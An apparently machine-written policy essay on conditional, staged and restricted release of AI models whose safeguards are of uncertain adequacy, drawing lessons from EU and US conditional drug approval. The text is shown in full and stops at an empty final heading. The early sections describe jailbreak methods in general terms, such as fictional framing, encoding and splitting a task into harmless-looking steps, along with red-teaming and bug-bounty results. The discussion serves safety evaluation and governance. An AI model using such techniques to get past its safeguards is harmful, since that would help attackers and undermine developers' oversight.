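# Conditional, staged and restricted release of AI models when it is unresolved whether their safeguards are adequate

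## Why the adequacy of safeguards can stay unresolved

After training a new model, an AI developer has to decide who may use it. If the model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon, the decision depends on the model's safeguards, the measures that prevent or limit harmful use. The developer, or sometimes a government, must make an adequacy judgement about whether the safeguards reduce a stated risk enough for a stated release. Often the answer is still uncertain when the planned testing ends, and this remaining uncertainty is called the residual doubt.

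When it is unresolved whether a model's safeguards are adequate, there are options between full release and withholding. Under restricted access, the developer admits only vetted users, or opens the model to everyone but blocks its riskiest functions. In a staged rollout, it releases the model to successively larger groups and decides again before each expansion. Conditional approval, which medicines regulators already use, gives permission on incomplete evidence but requires the missing evidence by a deadline and sets a consequence for failing to provide it. A developer can also commit to rollback conditions, which are findings stated in advance that would oblige it to tighten, suspend or withdraw a release. How much any of these options helps depends on why the adequacy of the safeguards is in doubt.

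### Safeguards and how people attack them

Developers build safeguards in layers. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers usually add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that score requests or answers for signs of misuse, and choose the score at which the system steps in. A low cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent work, since a hospital's security engineer and an extortionist may ask the same question about the same software flaw. The outer layers are monitoring for patterns of abuse over time and checks on who holds an account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes all of these layers in the safeguards on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, including a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

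A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. An attacker might set the request in a fictional scene, put it into code, or split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. Most jailbreaks work for one question or for a short while. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and it worries developers far more because thousands of people can copy it once one person has found it.

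Developers try to find such weaknesses before attackers do through red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to break the safeguards and report what worked. In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders for each weakness they find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of Astra, describes internal and external jailbreak testing, along with regression tests that retry jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Red-teaming produces a list of failures and a record of the effort spent finding them, but no direct count of the failures that nobody found.

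### What developers have to show before release

The leading developers publish frameworks that state when a dangerous capability calls for safeguards and how good those safeguards must be, but none of these frameworks sets a numerical standard for misuse safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Once a model reaches OpenAI's High capability level in one of these areas, the company may deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the model's capabilities, the evidence for the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or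 find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or "alternative deployment conditions". OpenAI's leadership then decides. The framework also lists trust-based access as a possible safeguard, on the argument that the people who get the model will not use it for severe harm.

A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The framework's wording supports this criticism, since it lists the kinds of evidence the committee should consider but not how much is enough. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, but it still applied the "sufficiently minimize" standard to Astra the following month.

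Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a standard for the whole industry. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons, developers should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. That will probably require a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably get round the safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. Its own firm duties are largely procedural. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final determination. The protections that Anthropic promises to maintain include a form of vetted access, with exemptions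 from the classifiers for trusted users.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, reasoning that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

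Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats safeguards as adequate if they have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". For the most dangerous capabilities, the company also requires a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google considers the size of the release, because a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one. For low-risk deployments, such as one to a few trusted testers, it may skip the full capability assessment if its governance body accepts the risk. It also considers what other companies' models can already do and how often people have tried to misuse such models. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

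The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, also relies on the word "acceptable". A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria that it sets and has to justify. The Code suggests staged access as one possible mitigation, starting with vetted users and widening as monitoring results come in. OpenAI, a signatory, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with the Code and with a Californian law. OpenAI says it adds "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. This record could be used to write rollback conditions, though OpenAI does not attach automatic consequences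 to it.

The terms "sufficiently", "strong" and "acceptable" set no threshold, so whoever applies the standard must choose one. A developer can follow any of these procedures faithfully, collect many test results, and still not know whether it has passed.

### The tests of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its first general release with a level of hacking ability that it had previously offered only to selected defenders. Vetted partners received the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic put classifiers on Fable 5 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. When a classifier fires, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but reported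 that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Several groups attacked these safeguards before launch. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent single-message requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, both plainly and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to extract help with a short offensive task and could restart or rewind whenever the system blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier generally available models. External red-teaming organisations found no universal jailbreak for long, multi-step tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial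 testing window.

Suppose that testers of a certain skill find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is *e*<sup>−1000*r*</sup>, which drops below 5% once *r* exceeds about 0.003. By the usual statistical convention, the bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are therefore evidence against a rate higher than about one per 330 hours of work, but not against a rate of one per 500 hours. A hobbyist would need a long time to put in 330 hours, but eight or nine people working full time could do it in a week.

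Even this modest bound holds only for attackers who resemble the testers. A thousand hours spread over many bounty hunters, some of whom may have given up after an evening, is weak evidence about what a small team of specialists could do. The institute's result supports this, since its skilled testers, working for a short time, got partway to a kind of jailbreak that the bounty had not produced. Their progress might have led nowhere, but it is still the more informative of the two findings, because a serious attacker would resemble the institute's testers more than the average bounty participant.

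The other tests support narrower conclusions. The result with the 30 public techniques is good evidence that an unskilled person cannot get past the safeguards by pasting a known trick from the internet into one message, but it provides little evidence about new tricks or long conversations. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack evaluations with the classifiers on, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those runs, so they measure whether the classifiers recognise an undisguised attack. The automated attacker worked mostly on simple tasks, some as basic as encrypting files on a remote server.

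Anthropic said that completely preventing jailbreaks of Fable 5 was probably impossible. It aimed to make any remaining jailbreak "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent" it before people use it at scale. The adequacy of the safeguards therefore depends less on whether a universal jailbreak exists than on how long an attacker needs to find one and whether the company would notice in time. Red-teaming provides evidence about how long the search takes, but the speed of detection depends on real traffic, and there was very little of that before launch. Anthropic judged the safeguards robust enough for general release, and later suspended access to the model for a time.

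### Four kinds of doubt

Some doubt remains only because there has been too little testing. More weeks of the same work by the same people would probably have shown whether the institute's partial progress could become a full universal jailbreak, and in such cases waiting makes sense. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. By the end, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The classifiers and monitoring behind the model have to handle the remaining 8.5%, so the refusal rate alone cannot show whether the safeguards as a whole are adequate. Under the simple model above, supporting a bound ten times as strong also takes ten times as many hours of testing that find nothing.

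Other doubts cannot be settled by any amount of testing before release, because the facts that would settle them do not exist yet. Nobody knows how many people will attack a new model, how much money they will spend, or what they will invent once they can share results. The reward limits how much effort a bounty hunter will make, and a ransomware gang may have far more to gain. A developer also cannot learn from laboratory tests how quickly its staff will spot an attack spread over many requests and hidden among ordinary work. Anthropic tacitly acknowledged this when it began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability, partly to catch new jailbreaks and attacks of this kind. Evidence about real attackers comes only from letting some number of people use the model for some time and for some purposes. A developer that withholds the model until these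 doubts are resolved will wait indefinitely, unless someone else releases a similar model and it can learn from their experience.

Whether safeguards are adequate also depends on the model's dangerous capabilities, and developers are often unsure what those are. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, a set of deployment and security measures it had designed for models that can help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

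OpenAI had the same difficulty with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 7, 2026, reported that the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI had an answer from expert-led assessments, in which Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the host computer.

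A single working attack proves that a model has a capability, but a failed attempt to draw it out may only mean that the testers did not try the right tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. More testing can quickly show that a model is dangerous but may never quite establish that it is not. If a developer treats the model as if it had the capability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, it can apply strong safeguards without resolving this doubt. This leaves open whether the safeguards are strong enough, and it burdens legitimate users. For Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, so it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, including those from researchers working on gene therapies.

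People can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about the release, and no experiment would show either side to be wrong. Even if everyone accepted that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would take a skilled team 500 hours, and that Anthropic would catch nine such teams out of ten, one person might think the risk reasonable because the model would give millions of programmers a better tool and defenders a head start. Another might think the release reckless, particularly if she runs a water utility with old software and gets little from the model herself.

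In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable as arguably the hardest step in safety engineering for general-purpose AI, because it requires both moral and technical judgement. They note that engineers in mature fields may be able to look up the answer in a technical standard that legislators have approved, but no such standard exists at the frontier of AI development. They argue that under the EU AI Act, neither engineers nor their managers should settle the moral part alone, and that an investigation into what society finds acceptable should inform it. OpenAI acknowledges a related technical gap in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It treats safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation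 or nuclear power.

The companies' frameworks reflect this disagreement. OpenAI sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries in one document, but in another, written for regulators, it includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Both definitions are defensible, and the same safeguards could pass under one and fail under the other. The companies also differ over what may count in favour of a release. Google may accept more risk from a model if a rival's equally capable model is already public with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements in such a case only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic weighs benefits to the world against the risk, and people value those benefits differently.

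More evidence cannot resolve this last kind of disagreement, though it can stop people from mistaking a factual dispute for a moral one. Evidence also leaves some doubt about safeguards, attackers and capabilities. Someone has to decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough, and test results alone cannot settle that. At present, that person usually works for the company that wants to release the model.

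## What makes an approval conditional: the model from medicines law

Medicines regulators also have to decide on incomplete evidence, but they do not work for the company that wants to sell the product. A company usually has to test a new drug in large clinical trials before selling it in the European Union. These trials can take years, and some patients with an aggressive cancer will die before the results arrive. The EU therefore lets some drugs onto the market early through a conditional marketing authorisation, which permits sale on less complete data than usual and requires the company to supply the rest. The main rules are in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006*.

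### What the regulator must find at the start

Only medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, for recognised public health emergencies or for rare diseases can take this route. The company applies to the European Medicines Agency, where an expert panel called the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use assesses the evidence. The European Commission takes the final decision. To support a conditional authorisation, the committee must find that:

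- the balance of benefit and risk is positive;
- the company will probably be able to provide comprehensive clinical data later;
- the medicine will meet an unmet medical need, because the EU has authorised no satisfactory treatment or because the new one has a major advantage over those it has authorised;
- the benefit to public health of having the medicine immediately outweighs the risk of not yet having the full data.

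The committee compares benefit with risk twice, and the two comparisons can lead to different answers. Suppose 120 people with a fatal cancer have taken a new drug and the tumours shrank in 50 of them. If the side effects are tolerable and such shrinkage usually means a longer life, the committee can find the balance positive. But if results from a large trial of the drug are due in two months, approving it today gives patients access only two months sooner, which may not justify the risk that the trial will show no benefit. In its *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements* (2016), the European Medicines Agency tells companies to compare immediate availability with availability once the full data are due, using numbers as far as possible.

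The committee can judge the balance positive without being certain. It can accept trials that are smaller or shorter than usual, or that measure something other than the outcome patients care about most. Tumour shrinkage, for example, is an intermediate endpoint, a result that is reasonably likely to translate into a benefit but does not directly measure it. Evidence on survival, from longer follow-up, or from patients whose disease resists treatment can come later. A vaccine maker can first show that its product provokes an immune response, and later that it prevents illness.

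The committee must still count the gaps in the data themselves as a risk. Because nobody can measure that risk precisely, the agency expects the early results to point to a compelling benefit. The company must also have adequately defined the drug's safety profile and finished the laboratory, animal and manufacturing studies. Regulators accept gaps in those studies only in an emergency. They reason that if the clinical evidence is thin, the rest of the evidence should leave as little doubt as possible. If the drug fails any of the four criteria and does not qualify for a standard authorisation either, the committee recommends refusal. The committee therefore cannot conditionally approve a drug when it cannot tell whether the drug does more good than harm.

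### Obligations, renewal and conversion

A conditional authorisation comes with specific obligations, which are studies or other duties that the company must complete by stated dates. The agency publishes the obligations and the dates, and the package leaflet must tell patients that the approval is conditional. For each study, the company explains which open question the results will resolve. It must also show that it can still carry out the study once the drug is on sale, when patients may be less willing to join a trial in which they might not receive the drug. The committee can recommend refusal if it does not expect the company to finish in time.

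The authorisation lasts one year. The company must apply for renewal and report on its progress at least six months before expiry, so the first report is due within about six months of approval. The committee then reassesses the balance of benefit and risk and recommends whether to maintain, change, suspend or revoke the authorisation. It can extend a due date only for reasons nobody could have expected at the start, and only if the benefits to patients still outweigh the remaining uncertainty. Between renewals, the company must submit safety reports at least every six months.

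A conditional authorisation expires automatically after one year only if the company fails to apply for renewal on time. Otherwise, it remains valid until the European Commission decides on the renewal, even if that takes longer than a year. The Commission included this rule so that medicines would leave the market only for public health reasons, not because of a slow procedure.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/5* (2019) sets out what happens when a company breaks an obligation. If the agency concludes that a company has failed to comply, the Commission must vary, suspend or revoke the authorisation. Varying it may only mean changing its terms, so the Commission must act but does not necessarily have to withdraw the drug. For certain breaches, the Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 2.5% of the company's average daily turnover in the EU until the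 breach ends.

Once the company has fulfilled its specific obligations, the Commission can convert the conditional authorisation into a standard one, which is valid for five years and can then be renewed.

The EU has just reformed these rules. The new medicines regulation enters into force on December 23, 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. A compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated early in 2026 keeps the main criteria but requires annual renewal only for the first three years, then renewal every two years. It also allows conditional approval of a new use for a drug already on sale. In April, the law firm HSF Kramer did not expect the agreed text to change before adoption (*Overview and Legislative Timeline*, 2026).

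### Other provisional routes for medicines

Conditional authorisation is for medicines whose full data are expected later. If full data are never expected, the EU can instead approve a medicine under exceptional circumstances. For example, the disease may be too rare to recruit enough patients for a normal trial, or the necessary experiment may be unethical. Under the Council of the EU's compromise text, the company must show objective and verifiable reasons for the missing data, and the approval carries conditions intended mainly to keep patients safe. The agency reassesses those conditions within two years, and then as often as the risk requires.

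In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered accelerated approval since 1992. A company can get approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to require this trial to be under way before approval. As in Europe, the drug can be sold while the company gathers the remaining evidence. However, the European authorisation expires after a year unless the company renews it, while the US approval lasts until the FDA withdraws it.

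An emergency use authorisation requires less evidence. Once the US health secretary declares that an emergency justifies such authorisations, the FDA can allow a product that "may be effective" if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks and there is no adequate approved alternative. The authorisation lapses when the declaration ends, whether or not the company has finished its studies. In December 2020, the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine received an emergency use authorisation in the United States and a conditional marketing authorisation in the EU. The EU's compromise text adds a similar emergency route, under which the company must apply for a more lasting authorisation as soon as it has enough data.

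The FDA can also require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which may restrict who can prescribe, dispense or receive a drug. Thalidomide treats a form of blood cancer and a complication of leprosy, but it causes severe birth defects. Only certified doctors and pharmacies can prescribe or dispense it, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. These restrictions control a known danger, so they can last as long as the drug is on sale.

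Restricted distribution and conditional approval are easy to confuse in AI because both are options between full release and withholding. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without cyber safeguards. This restricts who may use the model, much like the restriction on thalidomide. It would become a conditional approval if the partners' access also depended on Anthropic completing a specific study by a set date. A regulator can use both at once, since EU authorisations may include limits on a medicine's supply or use.

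### What the elements would mean for an AI model

The adequacy judgement for an AI model corresponds to the positive balance a medicine must have on the day of approval. Before a conditional release, the developer would have to judge from the evidence it already has that the safeguards reduce the stated risk enough, counting any remaining doubt as part of the risk. A promise of more tests would not be enough. If the developer could not judge the safeguards adequate for a release to everyone, it could consider limiting the release to fewer users or functions until it could judge them adequate for that smaller release.

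The AI equivalent of the laboratory and animal studies is testing that a developer can do without real users, such as red-teaming, capability evaluations and regression tests. The medicines rule would require the developer to finish this testing before release, except in an emergency. Fable 5 might not have met this requirement, because a strict version would have required Anthropic to delay release until the UK AI Security Institute had followed up its partial progress towards a universal jailbreak.

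The closest equivalent to a clinical trial is a limited release to real users, but the resemblance is weaker. Patients in a trial have the disease that the drug is meant to treat, and with careful recruitment they resemble the patients who will take it later. Users in a pilot release are unlike attackers because the developer chose them for their trustworthiness. A pilot can show how often classifiers block innocent work and whether monitoring copes with ordinary traffic. To learn about attacks from it, the developer has to pay skilled testers to behave like criminals.

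An unmet need would have to be more specific than a wish for better AI. Hospitals and power companies need to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and if existing tools miss many of those flaws, a model that finds them may offer a major advantage. The developer's revenue would not count as an unmet need, and a chatbot that writes slightly better emails would probably not qualify. Regulators assess a medicine for a particular use, and a developer could likewise release a model fully for everyday work but release its advanced security functions only conditionally.

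The need for a new model is harder to establish when a rival already offers a similar one. The European Medicines Agency has faced the same problem with drugs. While a drug has only conditional approval, its full benefit is unconfirmed, so a second drug can still qualify if the data suggest that it will meet the need at least as well. By the same logic, a rival's provisional release would not rule out another, but a well-tested model already in general use would make the case for releasing a new one early much weaker.

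The comprehensive data are harder to define. Drug companies and regulators have decades of experience with what a complete set of trials looks like for a given disease, while AI developers have no agreed standard for a complete test of safeguards. A developer could still state in advance which questions remain open and what would answer them, as a drug company must for each specific obligation. For a model with strong hacking abilities, the obligations might be:

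- within three months, an outside team as skilled as the UK institute's spends 2,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak;
- every month, testers with ordinary accounts run realistic attacks without warning, and the developer records how long its staff take to notice;
- within six months, an independent reviewer checks both sets of results and publishes a summary.

If the outside team found nothing, that would be evidence that the discovery rate is no higher than about one per 670 hours, by the same calculation as for the Fable 5 bug bounty. The unannounced attacks would measure detection speed, which is the main gap in the evidence for Fable 5.

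At renewal, the developer would have to judge adequacy again using the new results, and access would end if it did not. A year between renewals is probably too long, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports would be more suitable. The obligations should also pass to the next model if it uses the same safeguards. Otherwise, a company could escape each deadline by releasing a new version. At conversion, the developer would drop the special obligations and treat the release as ordinary.

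Expiry works only if someone can enforce it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch off access in minutes, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can keep using it. Conditions on an open-weight release would therefore be unenforceable. Conditions are also weak when the developer sets them itself, because it can extend its own deadlines. Medicines law separates the developer from the body that grants permission. Without an outside body to enforce the dates, a developer would be following most of the European mechanism voluntarily.

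### Attackers who adapt

If a good trial shows that a cancer drug prolongs life, doctors can expect roughly the same effect in similar patients a few years later, because nobody is trying to make the drug fail. A test of an AI model's safeguards can go out of date within weeks because someone has invented a new jailbreak, and publishing the result may have saved that person time by showing which attacks do not work. An AI developer therefore cannot complete the evidence once and for all, although conversion to a standard authorisation assumes that this is possible.

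Antibiotics are a partial parallel to AI safeguards, because bacteria evolve resistance and a drug that worked when regulators approved it may later stop working. The Council of the EU's compromise text allows regulators to require companies to keep monitoring for resistance after approval. Unlike bacteria, people who attack AI safeguards can plan their attacks and share successful ones online. But AI developers can retrain a classifier or close a group of accounts while the model stays in use, whereas a drug company cannot alter a molecule it has already sold.

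The best reply is to keep the renewals and drop the final conversion. After several good reviews, the developer could lengthen the interval between them, much as the EU plans to do after three years. It would return to the short interval if a new universal jailbreak were found. The developer could publish its obligations, its deadlines and whether it passed, while keeping the details of successful attacks private until it had fixed the weakness.

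### People who bear the risk without the benefit

A patient who takes a conditionally approved drug accepts some risk in the hope of getting better. She can read in the leaflet that the data are incomplete, discuss this with her doctor and refuse the drug. When someone misuses an AI model to attack a water company, the customers who lose their supply may never have used the model, and nobody asked whether they accepted the risk. The argument that desperate patients should be free to take a chance depends heavily on the risk being their own, so it does not apply to these customers.

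Medicines law does sometimes address risks to people other than the patient. The restrictions on thalidomide mainly protect unborn children, and careless use of an antibiotic can spread resistant infections to people who never took it. In such cases, regulators include the wider harm in their decision and limit how people use the drug. An AI developer could do the same if it counted harm to outsiders in full when weighing benefit against risk.

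Counting the harm to outsiders does not give them a choice, so they need some other protection. One option is to let a public body decide, since it answers to the people at risk as well as to the users. Another is to preserve liability, as in the EU's compromise text, where an authorisation does not affect the manufacturer's civil or criminal liability. If conditional release of an AI model worked the same way, the victims of an attack would at least keep any legal claims they had against the developer.

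Harm to outsiders is also harder to detect. A doctor who sees a patient with liver failure can check what the patient has been taking and report it. A company whose files have been stolen usually does not know whether the thief used AI, let alone which model. Anthropic retains traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, which would help investigators trace an attack, but only if the victim noticed and reported it within that time. A lack of reported incidents at renewal is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a drug, and the developer would need to rely more on deliberate tests.

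### Disasters too rare to measure

If a drug has a dangerous side effect, giving it to 1,000 people puts about 1,000 people at risk. One user of an AI model could harm many more people, so a small release does not limit the harm in the same way. A small release can still reduce the chance that a capable attacker gets access, especially if the developer vets the users or blocks the riskiest functions.

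The usual evidence from a cautious start is also much less informative for AI models than for medicines. If none of 1,000 patients suffers liver failure, regulators have good evidence that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If a developer releases a model for a year and nobody uses it to cause a mass-casualty attack, the calculation used for the bug bounty shows that this is good evidence only that the average rate is below about three such attacks a year. Ruling out a rate of one every ten years with the same confidence would take about 30 years without such an attack.

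Developers can partly avoid this problem by measuring something that happens more often, as drug companies do with tumour shrinkage. They can record how long skilled testers need to find a jailbreak, how many attacks the monitoring misses and how much harmful help the model gives before anyone stops it. These are only surrogates for catastrophe, and nobody has the history of real disasters needed to check how well they predict one. Smaller cyberattacks may provide some of the missing information, because criminals attempt many and some leave evidence. Using such measures, a conditional release can produce data relevant to the original doubt within a few months.

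Conditional approval suits the risk of biological weapons less well, because serious attempts are rare, a single success could be catastrophic, and no ethical experiment could show how often the safeguards would stop a real attack. The nearest precedent is approval under exceptional circumstances, in which regulators accept that they will never have full data. A developer in that position should not describe its release as a temporary arrangement that will end when the evidence is complete. If it releases the AI model at all, it should plan to keep restricting and reassessing it for as long as it is in use.

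## How conditional approval of medicines has worked in practice

Conditional approval works only if companies deliver the missing data and regulators act when the results are bad. The European and American schemes have run long enough for researchers to check whether this happens. The EU had granted 89 conditional marketing authorisations by the end of 2023, nearly half in the preceding four years, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. Most of the evidence concerns cancer drugs. These drugs made up more than 80% of US accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025).

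### When the missing data arrive

The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* reviews the first ten years of the European scheme, from July 2006 to June 2016. In that time the EU granted 30 conditional authorisations. By the end, 11 had become standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two pandemic flu vaccines for commercial reasons. The EU had not revoked or suspended any.

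The agency's figures on deadlines are also favourable. Of 83 specific obligations, 59 kept their original due date and 11 were extended by more than a year. Companies had completed 57 obligations and delivered the results more than a month late for only four of them. Medicines that reached a standard authorisation took a median of 4.2 years to convert, and the time ranged from six months to just over seven years.

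Academic researchers found more delay. Hoekman and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics and follow-up of postmarketing studies of conditionally authorized medicines*, listed the 59 studies that regulators had attached to 21 conditional authorisations up to April 2014, and used public registers to find when each ended. Of the 34 studies they could follow up, companies completed 26, but only 17 on time. The median delay was 274 days, although a quarter of the studies finished at least 121 days early.

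*Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (Bloem et al., 2019) examined 69 obligations for 26 medicines that the EU authorised between 2006 and 2016. Companies submitted the data late for 55% of the obligations. Regulators changed 27 of the 69 after authorisation, four of them substantially.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The European Medicines Agency measured lateness against the due date as amended. For example, it gave the maker of Adcetris, a lymphoma drug, five more years for one study, which will count as on time if the company meets the new date. The agency's punctuality figures also exclude obligations that companies had not yet completed, whereas Hoekman and colleagues included eight unfinished studies.

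The agency also treated delays of less than a month as minor. By its figures, at most 21 of the 57 completed obligations (37%) were either extended or at least a month late, so the 55% that Bloem and colleagues found probably includes short delays or obligations that fell due later. The agency reported new wording for 12 obligations and later dates for 24, so between 29% and 43% of the obligations changed, depending on how many had both changes. This is consistent with the 39% that Bloem and colleagues found.

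For patients, the original due date is the better measure of lateness, because regulators had that date in mind when they accepted incomplete data. Companies eventually deliver most of the data, but about half of it misses the original date, often by many months.

Slow recruitment was a common reason for the longest extensions. The agency accepted this reason for Adcetris because the disease is rare and the drug was already on the market, which made it harder to find patients for the study. Good results caused other delays, since a trial that must record a set number of deaths takes longer when patients live longer. The agency gave the maker of Xalkori, a lung cancer drug, more than three extra years to collect final survival data because the analysis required 238 deaths.

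More recent European approvals have started from limited evidence and taken about as long to resolve. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues followed 26 cancer drugs in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (2026). Nearly all the main trials behind these approvals had no comparison group, and the median trial measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients. By March 31, 2025, ten of the drugs had standard authorisations, two had lost or given up their authorisation, and 14 were still conditional. The median time to conversion or withdrawal was about 4.5 years.

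Regulators had planned for much of this wait. The final due date was a median of almost four years after approval, and more than five years after approval for nine drugs. Of the 14 drugs still conditional, ten had not reached their final due date and four had passed it, one of them by three years. That does not prove the companies were late, because the agency may still have been assessing the results or may have asked for another study.

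At the current pace, many cancer drugs will move to the two-year renewal interval under the EU's new medicines regulation before the main question about them is answered. Health systems also decide whether to pay for the drugs without waiting for the answer. Spain had agreed to pay for 22 of the 26 drugs by December 2025, and the median time from approval to that decision was 2.4 years.

American companies also miss deadlines. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* lists 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, of which 18 had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials. The problem extends beyond cancer and accelerated approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found from FDA records that many of the studies companies must carry out after a drug or medical device goes on sale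 were behind schedule or overdue.

### What regulators accept as confirmation

A company can win regular approval for a drug without showing that it helps patients live longer or feel better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to examine 129 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023, each for one use of one drug. Of the 46 approvals with more than five years of follow-up, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, but confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20.

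The numbers differ because the FDA accepts other kinds of evidence. It had converted 48 of all 129 approvals, including some more recent ones. It relied on longer survival in 19 cases and on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, in 21. In seven others it relied on how many tumours shrank, sometimes together with how long the effect lasted, although tumour shrinkage is also the usual basis for accelerated approval. It converted one approval despite a negative confirmatory trial.

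The figure of 20 out of 46 may understate how many of these drugs help patients, because patients with slow-growing cancers often go on to other treatments, which can hide a drug's effect on survival. For such cancers, Cliff recommends collecting good data on quality of life, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's account of the study, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). But he also warns that the FDA loses significant leverage when it converts an approval, which makes it harder to get further trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug.

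Confirmatory trials often test a drug in different patients from those the FDA first approved it for. In 30 of the 48 conversions to regular approval, the regular approval covered a different use, most often an earlier stage in the treatment of the same cancer. A drug that helps newly diagnosed patients may do little for those who have run out of other options. If the trial succeeds in the new group, doctors may never learn how well the drug works for the original one.

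European regulators have also changed the evidence they require. The European Medicines Agency originally required a randomised trial of Diacomit, a drug for a severe childhood epilepsy. The consortium running the trial disbanded, and new data suggested the trial would probably not have answered the question. The agency accepted observational data instead, which are easier to collect but make it harder to tell whether the drug caused any improvement.

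There is also evidence that conditionally approved drugs in Europe eventually reach the usual standard. Bloem, Bot and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-approval and post-approval availability of evidence and clinical benefit*, compared conditionally approved cancer drugs with those that had standard authorisation from the start. The conditional drugs began with less comprehensive evidence, but after conversion to standard authorisation the two groups had similar levels of evidence and clinical benefit. This is a good result for the obligations, but Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues point out that the same research group found the benefit often remained limited after conversion.

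### What happens when the results are bad

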